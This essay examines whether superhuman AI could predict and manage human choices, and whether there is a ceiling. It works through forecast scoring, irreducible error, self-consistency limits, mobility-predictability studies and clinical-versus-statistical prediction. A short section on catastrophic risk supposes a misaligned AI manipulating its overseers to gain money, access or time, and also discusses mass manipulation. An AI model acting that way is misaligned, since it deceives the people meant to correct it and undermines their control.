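# Could superhuman AI predict and manage human choices better than people do, and is there a ceiling?

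## What is being claimed, and how would one measure it?

Insurers, pollsters, psychologists and advertisers have tried for generations to predict what individuals and groups will do, first with questionnaires and tables, then with statistical models, and more recently with machine learning, where a program finds patterns in data without anyone specifying them. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has led some writers to go much further and claim that a superhuman system, one well beyond the best people at nearly every mental task, would predict people's choices so well that it could advise or steer them almost without error. Other writers think that people already predict one another about as well as anything can.

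The larger claim rests on a short argument.

1. People are fairly simple. Their choices follow from a modest number of habits, wants and circumstances, so there is a pattern to find.
2. A more capable system finds more of the pattern. Gains in capability therefore raise the accuracy of its predictions about people, and of its advice to them.
3. Anyone who can foresee how a person will respond to each possible message or offer can pick the one that gets the desired response. Accurate prediction thus gives the power to steer, that is, to change what people choose by persuasion, by the options on the table or by the order of events.
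4. So a superhuman system could manage people better than they manage themselves or one another, and would rarely get it wrong.

Few people state the claim this baldly, but its parts appear in print. The historian Yuval Noah Harari (2020), in *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*, told the World Economic Forum that biological knowledge, computing power and data together make it possible to "hack" human beings. He went from prediction to control in one sentence, saying that a system that understands us better than we understand ourselves can predict our decisions, "can manipulate our feelings and decisions, and can ultimately make decisions for us".

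Two years earlier, Harari had made a weaker claim. In a Guardian essay, quoted at length in the Why Evolution Is True blog post *Is belief in free will dangerous?* (2018), he wrote that governments and corporations cannot know anyone perfectly and do not need to. He argued that it is enough to know people a little better than they know themselves, and that most people know themselves badly. This claim compares the machine only with the person in question, and Harari leaves open how often the machine is wrong.

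The psychologist Daniel Kahneman (2019), in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"*, reached a similar conclusion from nearly the opposite premise. He wrote that "the main characteristic of people is that they are very noisy", meaning that they respond differently when shown the same thing twice. He argued that a program that observed someone's choices would make better choices for that person because it would be free of the noise. But noise also makes a person's choices hard to predict, so a program can give someone better advice without being able to predict accurately what they will do. If a diner would order the fish today and the steak tomorrow, from the same menu and for no reason, a program cannot predict which he will order, though it may well pick the dish he would enjoy more on average.

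An old idea in cognitive science is that a person is a simple system whose behaviour looks complicated only because the surroundings are complicated. If so, the premise that people are simple supports the argument less than it seems to, because anyone who wants to predict a person must also predict the surroundings.

Advertising illustrates the gap between predicting choices and controlling them. The business magazine Fortune (2021) reported a case in which the success rate rose to about 1.5 in 10,000. Such a gain may pay for itself while leaving almost every individual choice unchanged. The figure is weak evidence about superhuman systems, because it predates chatbots that can hold a conversation.

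### Why the argument matters for catastrophic risk

People who study catastrophic risk from AI care about this argument partly because of manipulation. A system whose goals differed from its makers' could persuade its overseers to give it money, access or time, and it would do so more easily if it could predict how each of them would react.

People can come to defer to algorithms without being tricked. *In the Church of Big Data* (ArtsJournal, 2016) quotes Harari as expecting authority to pass from humans to algorithms once the algorithms know us better than we know ourselves. He told Nautilus, in *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, that letting computers decide would in some cases be a very good idea, starting with driving. Each such handover may be sensible on its own, but if people let one kind of system make most of their decisions, and that system has a flaw or a goal of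 its own, few of them will still have the habit or the authority to overrule it.

How good the AI would have to be depends on its use. To be worth deferring to, it need only do better than the person would have done alone, and Gooen notes in *Can/should we automate most human decisions, pre-AGI?* that this bar is often very low. Manipulating a particular official on a particular day requires something closer to reliability, but a manipulator with a million targets can tolerate failing on nearly all of them.

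Sceptics dispute the argument on several grounds. Heninger and Johnson, in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, argue that more intelligence does not always bring more foresight: "Even unbounded cognitive ability does not imply unbounded skill when interacting with the world." They rely mainly on chaos theory, the study of systems, such as the weather, in which a tiny uncertainty grows exponentially. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that in some fields people are already close to the irreducible error, the error that even the best possible predictor would make. Their two examples are forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interest, and they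 predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at either. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, likewise expect diminishing returns to intelligence in social manipulation.

One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay objects that people are already easy to manipulate, and that ordinary human manipulators do it without superintelligence. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, counts their predictions about forecasting and persuasion among those that events have falsified or soon will. Heninger and Johnson accept that many tasks leave ample room for machines to outperform humans, and chaos can establish that a ceiling exists but not how high it is. Harari concedes that perfect knowledge of a person is impossible. None of these writers defends perfect prediction. They disagree about how far a machine could surpass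 people and how much error would remain.

### Measuring a prediction

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of predictions or pieces of advice that turn out right, but it is also the easiest to inflate. Suppose a commuter goes to work on 98 of every 100 Tuesdays. Anyone who predicts every week that she will go will be right 98 percent of the time without knowing anything else about her. That 98 percent is the base rate, how often the outcome occurs in general, and a predictor deserves credit only for improving on it. Now suppose she picks her lunch from four dishes that she eats equally often. Always guessing the same dish would be right only 25 percent of the time, so 98 percent accuracy would be remarkable.

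Scott Alexander makes the same point about forecasting contests in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. We can't judge a forecaster who "gets 85% of questions right" without knowing how hard the questions were, since anyone could get a perfect score by predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

Weather forecasters learned early that raw accuracy can rank a useful forecaster below someone who always predicts that a rare event won't happen. In the 1880s John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 tornado forecasts and claimed an accuracy of 95.6 to 98.6 percent. The National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts* notes that he would have been right 98.2 percent of the time had he forecast "no tornadoes" every time. But his forecasts had some skill. He predicted a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times. That caught 55 percent of the 51 tornado events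 on record, with false alarms on fewer than 3 percent of the occasions without a tornado. *Finley Tornados*, from the Australian weather and climate research body CAWCR, puts his improvement over random chance at 36 percent, which means he closed about a third of the gap between chance and perfect forecasting.

Many of the human choices that matter most are rare. In a given week, few employees resign and few couples separate. A program that always predicts "no change" will therefore be highly accurate but miss every resignation and separation.

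Percentile rank is the share of people that a predictor or adviser outperforms. It doesn't measure accuracy on its own. A student who beats 98 percent of her class on a very hard exam may have answered barely half the questions correctly, while the lowest scorer on an easy exam may have got nine out of ten right.

Many predictors give probabilities instead of a plain yes or no. Their calibration is how closely those probabilities match observed frequencies. A forecaster is well calibrated at 70 percent if it rains on seven of every ten days given a 70 percent chance of rain. Calibration is desirable, but a forecaster can achieve it without distinguishing one day from another. If the commuter travels to work on 98 percent of Tuesdays, someone who gives a 98 percent chance every Tuesday is perfectly calibrated but will never pick out the Tuesday when she stays at home.

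The Brier score does better. For each forecast, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and square the result. Then average over all the forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ the probability given in forecast i, and oᵢ the outcome, 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

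Two people forecast whether the commuter will come in on each of 100 Tuesdays. A neighbour knows only her habit and says 98 percent every week, which gives him a Brier score of 0.0196. A colleague who can see her calendar says 50 percent for four Tuesdays and 100 percent for the other 96. She comes in on all 96 and on two of the four, so his score is 0.01, about half the neighbour's. Both men are perfectly calibrated, and both get 98 out of 100 if they have to answer yes or no. Only the Brier score reflects the colleague's extra knowledge about particular weeks.

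Brier scores from different sets of questions are not directly comparable. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* reports that prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, beat a constant guess of 50 percent by 0.04 on sports. Professional forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website, beat it by 0.13 on questions that were mostly about geopolitics. Leagues work hard to keep games even, whereas many geopolitical questions have one answer that is much more likely than the others, so the difference in scores doesn't show that the sports bettors were three times worse at forecasting.

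### What "from 66 to 98 percent" could mean

These distinctions begin to matter when someone puts numbers on the argument. For example, a claim that advice today comes from "the top 66 percent of people", and that superhuman AI will raise this toward 98 percent, would sound precise but could have many different meanings.

Read literally, being in the top 66 percent only means being better than the bottom third, and being in the top 98 percent means being better than just the bottom 2 percent. On this reading, the AI made the advice rank lower.

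A more charitable reading is that the figures are percentile ranks, and advice moves from the 66th percentile to the 98th. The effect on accuracy depends on how much advisers differ from one another. Suppose that human advisers are right 60 percent of the time on average, and that their accuracy follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 4 percentage points. The 66th percentile is 0.41 standard deviations above the average, and the 98th is 2.05 above it. Accuracy therefore rises from about 61.6 percent to about 68.2 percent, which means the adviser is still wrong almost one time in three.

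The figures could instead be accuracies, meaning that advice goes from being right 66 percent of the time to 98 percent. Errors would then fall from 34 percent to 2 percent, a factor of 17.

| Reading | Accuracy at "66" | Accuracy at "98" | Errors shrink by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile ranks, standard deviation 2 points | 60.8% | 64.1% | 1.1 |
| Percentile ranks, standard deviation 4 points | 61.6% | 68.2% | 1.2 |
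| Percentile ranks, standard deviation 10 points | 64.1% | 80.5% | 1.8 |
| Accuracy | 66% | 98% | 17 |

The average of 60 percent and the three spreads are assumptions, and a wider spread in advisers' skill would produce a bigger gain. But even at a spread of 10 points, the gain is far smaller under the percentile reading than under the accuracy reading.

The gap widens when a plan needs several correct calls in a row, as a long campaign of manipulation might. If the calls are independent, an adviser who is right 66 percent of the time gets ten in a row about 1.6 percent of the time, and one who is right 98 percent of the time manages it in 82 percent of attempts. Under the percentile reading with a spread of 4 points, the chance of ten in a row goes from 0.8 percent to 2.2 percent. (A manipulator who can watch the results and correct course does not need an unbroken run, so this overstates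 the difficulty of steering someone over time.)

Percentile rank also barely distinguishes between advisers who are better than almost everyone. With the same average of 60 percent and spread of 4 points, the best adviser in a million would be right about 79 percent of the time. A machine at 80 percent would outrank that person and practically everyone else, but would still give bad advice one time in five. A machine at 98 percent would be more than nine standard deviations above the human average, yet its percentile rank would be almost the same. Evidence that an AI beats people, even all people, therefore cannot by itself show that it is nearly always right.

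Small samples make ranks even less reliable. If an adviser's true accuracy is 60 percent, a score based on 50 independent pieces of advice will vary by about 7 points by chance. That is more than the 4 points of real difference assumed between advisers, so a single contest of that length would rank many of them in the wrong order.

The accuracy reading also needs a definition of "right" advice. We can check a prediction by seeing whether the event happens, but advice has to improve on what the person would have done without it, which nobody observes. The meteorologist Allan Murphy, whose scheme the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research sets out, distinguished a forecast's quality, how well it matches what happened, from its value, how much it benefits someone making a decision. Telling the commuter every Monday night that she will go to work tomorrow is a high-quality forecast,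 but it doesn't help her because she would have set her alarm anyway.

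## What sets the ceiling on predicting a choice?

A machine could predict people's choices correctly 98 percent of the time only if its data were almost enough to determine those choices and it learned nearly everything that could be learned from the data. In *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) separate these two requirements with a standard statistical formula. They used it to explain why algorithms had predicted children's school grades so badly, and they also asked the families about this.

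### Irreducible error and learning error

Suppose a predictor knows some facts X about each case and uses them to make a prediction f(X) of an outcome Y. Cases with the same X look identical to the predictor but can still turn out differently. Their average outcome, written E[Y | X], is the best prediction anyone can make from X if squared error is the yardstick. The expected squared error of any actual prediction then splits into two parts:

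E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − E[Y | X])²] + E[(E[Y | X] − f(X))²]

The middle expression is the irreducible error, which measures how far individual outcomes are from the average outcome for cases with the same X. The last expression is the learning error, which measures how far the prediction is from that average. If Y is 1 or 0 and f(X) is a probability, the left-hand side is the expected Brier score.

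Suppose a café owner forecasts whether a regular customer will order coffee or tea. The customer orders coffee 80 percent of the time on wet days, which make up half the year, and 40 percent of the time on dry days. If an event has probability p and the forecast is exactly p, the expected squared error is p(1 − p). That is 0.16 on wet days and 0.24 on dry days, so an owner who makes perfect use of the weather still has an average squared error of 0.20. An owner who has noticed only that the customer orders coffee on 60 percent of days forecasts 60 percent every day. That forecast is 20 points off in either weather, which adds 0.2² = 0.04 of learning error.

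Suppose the owner can also see the customer's diary. The customer has a morning meeting on half of wet days and half of dry days. On wet days she orders coffee every time she has a meeting and 60 percent of the time when she doesn't. On dry days she orders it 70 percent of the time when she has a meeting and 10 percent of the time when she doesn't.

| What the owner uses | Irreducible error | Learning error | Total | Orders guessed correctly |
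|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her overall habit, ignoring the weather | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 60% |
| The weather, used perfectly | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 70% |
| The weather and the diary, used perfectly | 0.135 | 0 | 0.135 | 80% |

The owner raises his accuracy from 60 to 70 percent by thinking harder about what he already knows. To reach 80 percent he needs the diary, because more thought about the weather won't help. The information in the diary reduces an error that had seemed irreducible.

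"More data" to make humans predictable can mean records of more people or more facts about each person. Records of more people, like a better algorithm, reduce only the learning error. More facts about each person can reduce the irreducible error. Lundberg and colleagues point out that the choice of facts also affects the learning error, and that in practice extra facts can increase it, because the predictor has more combinations to learn from the same number of cases.

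Irreducible error can come from events after the forecast, such as the customer meeting a friend who talks her into tea; from facts nobody recorded, such as a headache; and from facts recorded too coarsely, such as "wet" for both drizzle and a downpour. A superhuman system could not remove any of these errors by reasoning from the weather record alone. It might well work out that the diary would help, but somebody would have to give it access. So greater capability leads to greater accuracy only until the learning error is gone.

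### Can anyone know where the ceiling is?

Yan and Rahal (2025) argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that how predictable an outcome is always depends on the information set, meaning everything the predictor knows when it makes the prediction. Error that is "irreducible" with one information set is therefore not necessarily permanent. If social scientists find an outcome hard to predict from today's surveys, this shows a limit of the surveys, and the outcome may still be predictable from other data.

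They split the error of a prediction more finely:

error = error from badly measured features + error from a badly measured outcome + error from an imperfect model + aleatoric error

Every term before the last is epistemic error, which comes from gaps in knowledge that someone could in theory fill. The last term, aleatoric error, is the inherent randomness that would remain even with a perfect model and perfect measurements of everything relevant. Only this error is irreducible in Yan and Rahal's sense, and nobody can observe it separately. A researcher whose model has stopped improving can't tell whether the remaining error is random or whether better measurements would reduce it. She also can't know what later researchers will be able to measure. Yan and Rahal give the example of epigenetic data, records of chemical changes that affect how genes work, which only recently became feasible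 to collect.

Aleatoric error also depends on the question. A person's vote at the next election is easier to predict than their vote three elections from now. Predicting whether someone will have a child involves a different amount of randomness from predicting when.

The disagreement with Lundberg and colleagues is partly about wording, since they also define irreducible error relative to a particular task and say that it changes when the task does. But it is easy to leave out the task, as in the sentence "life outcomes are unpredictable". Yan and Rahal conclude that, for now, "we should only tentatively discuss how predictable things are with current data and technology".

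A researcher can still claim a ceiling in a narrower sense, as a limit on how well any predictor can do with given information, for a given outcome, in a population that stays the same. She can sometimes prove that limit without having found the best algorithm. For example, if two people with identical records make different choices, any algorithm that uses only those records and has to predict a single choice will be wrong about at least one of the two people.

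Forecasting results can't establish a maximum accuracy for all future predictors, whatever they know. Chaos may impose such a limit, but a failed forecast doesn't reveal how high it is. Successes tell us more than failures. If a model is right 80 percent of the time, the ceiling for its information is at least about 80 percent, whereas the failure of hundreds of researchers shows only what they managed with the data they had.

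### People who disagree with themselves

One conditional ceiling on prediction, a person's self-consistency, can be measured without an algorithm. It is how often she gives the same answer when she is asked the same question again after a while. If the gap is short enough, lasting traits such as her upbringing, politics and temperament are the same both times, whether or not anyone has measured them, so they can't explain a change in her answer.

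Suppose the question has two options and she picks the one she favours with probability q, which is at least one half. Two independent answers agree if she picks the favoured option twice, which has probability q², or the other option twice, which has probability (1 − q)². The rate of agreement is therefore

A = q² + (1 − q)²

A predictor who knows her preferences can't do better than name the favoured option every time, and will be right with probability q. Solving for q gives the ceiling in terms of something a survey can measure:

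q = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

For example, if q is 90 percent, A is 82 percent. Someone who predicts her next answer by copying her last one will be right 82 percent of the time, while someone who knows which option she favours will be right 90 percent of the time. By averaging out the noise, a program can therefore predict a person better than her own previous answer does.

Real questionnaires mix questions on which people never waver with others on which they might as well toss a coin. The same average agreement can come from many such mixtures, so A only pins the ceiling down to a range:

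A ≤ best possible accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

The ceiling is at its upper end when q is the same for every question. For each question, (2q − 1)² equals twice its agreement rate minus 1. An average of numbers never exceeds the square root of the average of their squares, so for a given average agreement rate, variation in q can only lower the ceiling. The lower end holds because q minus the agreement rate equals (1 − q)(2q − 1), which is never negative when q is at least one half. The ceiling equals the lower end when every question is either completely settled (q = 1) or a coin toss (q = 1/2).

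| Self-consistency (A) | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72% |
| 70% | 70% | 82% |
| 81% | 81% | 89% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |
| 96% | 96% | 98% |

When Joon Sung Park and colleagues asked people the same survey questions two weeks apart, people gave the same answer about 81 percent of the time. For two-option questions, that would put the ceiling on prediction accuracy between 81 and 89 percent. It would be 81 percent if people always gave the same answer to 62 percent of the questions and chose between the two options with equal odds on the rest. With more than two options, the ceiling is at least the rate of agreement and at most its square root, so 81 percent agreement allows a ceiling of no more than 90 percent. For a prediction accuracy of 98 percent to be possible, people would have to repeat their answers at least 96 percent of the time,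 or 98 percent if all their inconsistency came from questions they answered with equal odds.

The formula behind these figures assumes that a person's two answers are independent, and they may not be. People who remember their last answer may repeat it, which raises A and makes the ceiling look too high. A taste for variety lowers A and makes the ceiling look too low. For example, a diner who alternates between fish and steak never orders the same dish two days running, but anyone who knew yesterday's order could predict today's perfectly.

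The formula also assumes that q stays the same between the first and second time a person is asked. If a woman is certain to say yes in March, changes jobs in April, and is then certain to say no in June, she will look inconsistent even though both answers were predictable when she gave them. A shorter gap leaves less time for such changes, but it also makes people more likely to remember their first answer.

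The self-consistency ceiling assumes that the predictor knows nothing about the occasion, and for a superhuman predictor this is the assumption that matters most. Suppose an employee agrees to overtime whenever she has slept well and refuses whenever she hasn't, and she sleeps well half the time. Her self-consistency is 50 percent, and so is the ceiling, but a predictor with access to her sleep tracker would be right every time. Some of the noise that Kahneman regards as people's main characteristic may likewise be a response to circumstances that nobody recorded. Self-consistency therefore sets a ceiling for a predictor that knows everything lasting about a person and nothing about the moment. Such a predictor can't exceed the ceiling by reasoning better, but it might do so with data about the moment, such as a phone's records.

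### The 93 percent ceiling on where people go

The best-known estimate of a ceiling on predicting human behaviour comes from phone records. In *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, Song et al. (2010) used three months of billing data on 50,000 people selected from about 10 million mobile phone users. The data showed the nearest phone tower for each call, and a tower covered about 3 square kilometres on average. Song et al. estimated that the best possible algorithm, given a person's past movements, could name the right tower for the next hour 93 percent of the time.

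The calculation uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a choice among 64 equally likely places has 6 bits, since six yes-or-no questions are enough to find the right one. If a typical user had moved at random among the towers she had visited, her entropy would have been about 6 bits. Her actual entropy was about 0.8 bits, equivalent to choosing each hour among 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 equally likely places.

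To estimate that entropy, Song et al. used an idea from data compression. Someone with a strict routine produces a sequence of places in which long stretches repeat earlier ones, and a computer can store such a sequence in little space. For each point in a sequence of n hours, one finds the length Λ of the shortest stretch starting there that has not occurred before. The estimate is

S ≈ log₂ n / (average of Λ)

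Long repeated stretches make Λ large and the entropy small.

A result called Fano's inequality then turns entropy into a ceiling on accuracy. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, set out the steps. Call the probability of the likeliest next place p. The other N − 1 places share the remaining probability, 1 − p, in some way that we don't know, but the uncertainty is greatest if they share it equally. The actual entropy S therefore cannot exceed the entropy of that equal split:

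S ≤ −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) + (1 − p) log₂(N − 1)

The right-hand side falls as p rises from 1/N to 1, so for any measured S there is a largest p that satisfies the inequality. No predictor can be right more often than that. Because of the curve's shape, the same limit holds for averages over many different histories. When S is 0.8 bits and N is 64 places, the largest p is about 0.93.

Song et al. were most surprised by how little this figure varied. They found nobody with a ceiling below 80 percent, and people who regularly covered hundreds of kilometres were as predictable as those who stayed within about ten. Much of the predictability came from the order and timing of visits, since the typical ceiling was only about 30 percent when calculated from the share of time spent at each place alone. Simply guessing the person's usual place for that hour of the week was right about 70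 percent of the time, and about 90 percent at night.

This supports the premise that people are simple less strongly than it seems to, because the method counts correctly predicting that someone will stay put as a success. Someone asleep at home at 2 a.m., for example, will almost certainly still be there at 3 a.m. *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* (Ikanovic and Mollgaard, 2016) measured how much this matters, using phone location data from 604 participants in a study at a Danish university. At roughly the scales of time and distance that Song et al. had used, it found a ceiling of 95.5 percent, but simply predicting that people would stay where they were was already right 88.3 percent of the time.

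They then removed the time people spent staying in one place and kept only the moves, to test how well they could predict where a person would go next. The ceiling fell to 71.1 percent. A simple model that picks the place the person has most often gone to from her current one was right 39.8 percent of the time. *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (Cuttone, Lehmann and González, 2016) found a similar drop among 454 people from the same Danish project, from about 95 percent for the next quarter of an hour to 68 percent for the next place. One reason is that between 20 and 25 percent of moves were to places the person had never been before, which a model can't identify from her past visits alone. People also visited about 70 percent of their places only once.

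The ceiling also depends on the scale of the map. Smolak, Siła-Nowicka and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of human mobility data scales and processing on movement predictability*, processed the movements of 500 Londoners at many resolutions. The ceiling for predicting the next place a person would go was 36.3 percent with a fine grid and 79.5 percent with the coarsest. For predicting where a person would be in the next time interval, it ranged from 87.6 to 99.8 percent. If the squares are big enough, a person never leaves hers and her location is perfectly predictable. Smolak and colleagues note that published ceilings range from 43 to 95 percent. In *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility* (2021), the ceiling was typically about 40 percent, with a wide spread, for users of Gowalla, an app on which people announced where they were. Twenty-three of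 the users never returned to any place.

| Source | What the algorithm has to predict | Ceiling | A simple rule achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song et al. | Phone tower in the next hour | 93% | 70% (usual place for that hour) |
| Ikanovic and Mollgaard | Location in the next hour, 1.7 km squares | 95.5% | 88.3% (stays put) |
| Cuttone and colleagues | Location in the next 15 minutes, 50 m squares | about 95% | about 70% (stays put) |
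| Ikanovic and Mollgaard | Next place the person goes | 71.1% | 39.8% (usual next place) |
| Cuttone and colleagues | Next place the person goes | 68% | about 40% (usual next place) |

These ceilings can all be right because they apply to different questions. People are highly predictable for the purpose of planning a phone network's capacity, which depends on where they are. But someone who wants to influence a decision usually cares about the moments when a person might do something else, and the 93 percent figure includes very few of those.

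#### Errors in the ceiling itself

The entropy method can also misestimate the ceiling. Song et al. assumed that a person could move within an hour to any tower she had ever used, though most would have been out of reach. Xu and colleagues describe later work by Smith and colleagues that counted only the places people had moved to directly from a given location. Fewer possible places mean a lower ceiling for the same entropy. With 0.8 bits and five possible places, for example, the formula gives 87 percent instead of 93. Cuttone and colleagues report that this correction lowered the ceiling to between 81 and 85 percent.

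Other errors make the calculated ceiling too low. The compression estimate approaches the true entropy only slowly as the record gets longer. On short records the estimate is usually too high, according to *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018), which makes the ceiling too low. In *Examining the Limits of Predictability of Human Mobility* (2019), Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues tested seven kinds of model on location data from Lyon, the Lake Geneva region and Beijing. Recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory of earlier steps in a sequence, scored above the calculated ceiling. The researchers think this happened because the entropy estimate misses connections between visits that are far apart in time. They calculated the ceiling for each dataset as a whole, not for each person, so the comparison is rough. But they also cite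 earlier work by Lu and colleagues, who calculated a ceiling of 88 percent for half a million phone users and then reached 91 percent with a model that used only the person's current location.

If a working model exceeds a calculated ceiling, that figure is not the true ceiling for the model's task, whatever formula produced it. In this field at least, calculated ceilings are estimates that can be too high or too low.

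Gaps in the records add further uncertainty. The data included a phone's location only when its owner used it, so Song et al. had no location for about 70 percent of a typical user's hours and had to extrapolate. When Smolak and colleagues tested the extrapolation method by deleting records from complete histories, its hourly entropy estimates were off by 25 percent on average. For a typical user with 64 places, an error of that size would move the ceiling only to about 91 or 95 percent. The sample may matter more. *Multiscale entropy rate analysis of complex mobile agents* points out that the subjects were mostly city dwellers who used their phones regularly.

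Even a flawless version of the calculation would apply only to a predictor that knows just a person's past locations. It leaves out her calendar, her messages and the train timetable, any of which might reveal a trip to a place she has never visited. More data may not help, though. Xu and colleagues describe an attempt to combine Instagram check-ins with those from Foursquare, another location-sharing app, which brought no significant gain in predictability. People used Foursquare for their routine movements and Instagram for places they found attractive or sociable. Extra knowledge can't lower the best possible accuracy on a fixed question, but merging the two apps changed the question, because the algorithm now had to predict both kinds of visit.

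### How much of the pattern has anyone found?

A ceiling is most useful alongside the performance of existing predictors. A wide gap between the two leaves room for a cleverer system to improve, and a narrow one means that only new information will help. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, turned this comparison into a number for theories of human behaviour. A theory's completeness is the share of the possible improvement over a naive guess that it achieves:

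completeness = (error of the naive guess − error of the theory) / (error of the naive guess − lowest possible error)

All the errors here are for predicting the same outcome from the same facts. A theory scores 0 if it predicts no better than the naive guess, and 1 if it predicts as well as the facts allow.

In the café, the naive guess of "60 percent coffee" has an error of 0.24, and the best forecast from the weather has an error of 0.20. A theory of the customer with an error of 0.21 is therefore 75 percent complete. Using the diary as well reduces the lowest possible error to 0.135, so the same theory with the same forecasts is only 29 percent complete.

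*The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017) uses stock prices and planets to show how the available facts limit the accuracy of a prediction. Past prices and returns are only a small part of what might affect a stock's future price, so even the best forecast based on them leaves much of the variation unexplained. Astronomers' measurements, by contrast, predict the motion of planets well.

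The lowest possible error is hard to find. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated it with machine learning, so a theory will look more complete than it is if the algorithm misses part of the pattern. They tested the measure on three problems: predicting what sure payment people value as much as a given gamble, how people play a game for the first time, and what sequences people produce when asked to make up a random one. Completeness varied considerably among existing models. Researchers who want better predictions should look for new facts to measure if completeness is high, and for better models of the facts they have if it is low. A superhuman AI would have most to add when completeness is low, since it could improve on existing theories without learning anything new about the people involved.

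A high completeness score can overstate how good a theory is. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) notes that the original measure uses only the best-fitting version of each theory, so a theory with many adjustable settings is scored on its best one, however badly the others fit. We learn little from a theory's fit to people's choices if it could have fitted almost anything, so researchers pair completeness with a measure of restrictiveness, which *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes as a test of how well the theory can also fit made-up data.

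Completeness also doesn't measure how much of people's behaviour is predictable. Suppose the naive guess has an error of 0.25 and the lowest possible error is 0.24. A theory with an error of 0.2405 is 95 percent complete but barely better than tossing a coin. Even when a short formula captures nearly all of the pattern in people's choices, those choices can be hard to predict, because the pattern accounts for so little of what they choose.

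## When do formulas predict people better than people do?

Psychologists and sociologists compared short formulas with expert judges long before machine learning. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) dates the first comparison to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess reported on 3,000 people paroled in Illinois. Burgess took 21 facts about each person, such as the nature of the crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

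Paul Meehl's book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) surveyed about 20 studies that compared clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the evidence in his head, with statistical prediction, in which a fixed rule such as a formula or a table combines it. Meehl scored one study for the experts, but after a critic corrected its figures, the rule had done at least as well as the expert in every study. But the studies covered a narrow range of outcomes. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's remark that all but one were about predicting reoffending, recovery from a major psychosis or success in training.

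Forty years later Grove and Meehl counted 136 studies, covering health as well as behaviour. The rule was clearly more accurate in 64, the expert was clearly more accurate in 8, and the two were nearly tied in the other 64. The smallest gap that counted as clear was about 60 percent against 50. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the full analysis, found that rules were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the method, rules were clearly more accurate in 33 to 47 percent of studies and experts in 6 to 16 percent.

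An average advantage of 10 percent is modest, but some studies found much larger gaps. In one study of 343 patients with schizophrenia, a 30-item scale correctly predicted the outcome of electroshock therapy for about 81 percent of them, while the hospital's psychiatrists were correct for about 45 percent.

In most of the 136 studies, the experts saw all the information the rule used and more, and in none did the rule have more information than the experts. Yet Grove and colleagues found that experts did relatively worse when the evidence included interviews. One possible reason is that experts give vivid impressions too much weight, which adds to their learning error.

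### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) showed that a formula can beat an expert without being fitted to the outcomes. Goldberg used ratings from 29 clinical psychologists, who had each rated 861 psychiatric patients from "least" to "most psychotic" based on 11 scores from a personality test. Hospitals had already diagnosed every patient as either psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. This linear model of the judge was built without using the diagnoses.

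He then correlated each psychologist's and each model's ratings with the diagnoses. A correlation of 0 means the ratings are unrelated to the diagnoses, and 1 means a perfect match. The typical psychologist scored 0.28 and the typical model 0.31. The model beat the psychologist it was based on in 86 percent of cases. When Goldberg built each model from only a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, the model still beat its psychologist 72 percent of the time.

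The explanation is that people are inconsistent. A psychologist who is bored, tired or distracted will rate the same profile differently on different days, and this variation can only reduce accuracy. The model applies his usual weights every time. It also loses something, because it leaves out any valid insight that a weighted sum can't express. Goldberg used an equation that shows both effects:

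judge's correlation = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ is how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnosis, and Rₛ is how well a weighted sum predicts the judge's ratings. G is the correlation between those two weighted sums. C measures whether the judge's departures from his weighted sum help predict the diagnosis. The model of the judge is his weighted sum, and its correlation with the diagnosis is G·Rₑ.

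For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68 and Rₑ was 0.46, so the model scored 0.68 × 0.46 ≈ 0.31. Rₛ was 0.77, which reduced the psychologist's own score to 0.24. With C at 0.08, the second term added about 0.05. The total of 0.29 differs slightly from the actual 0.28 because these are averages over 29 people. So the psychologists did use some valid information that the model left out, but it raised their accuracy by less than their inconsistency lowered it.

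Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists gave 0.35. A model of that average did no better, which fits the explanation, since averaging had already removed most of the noise.

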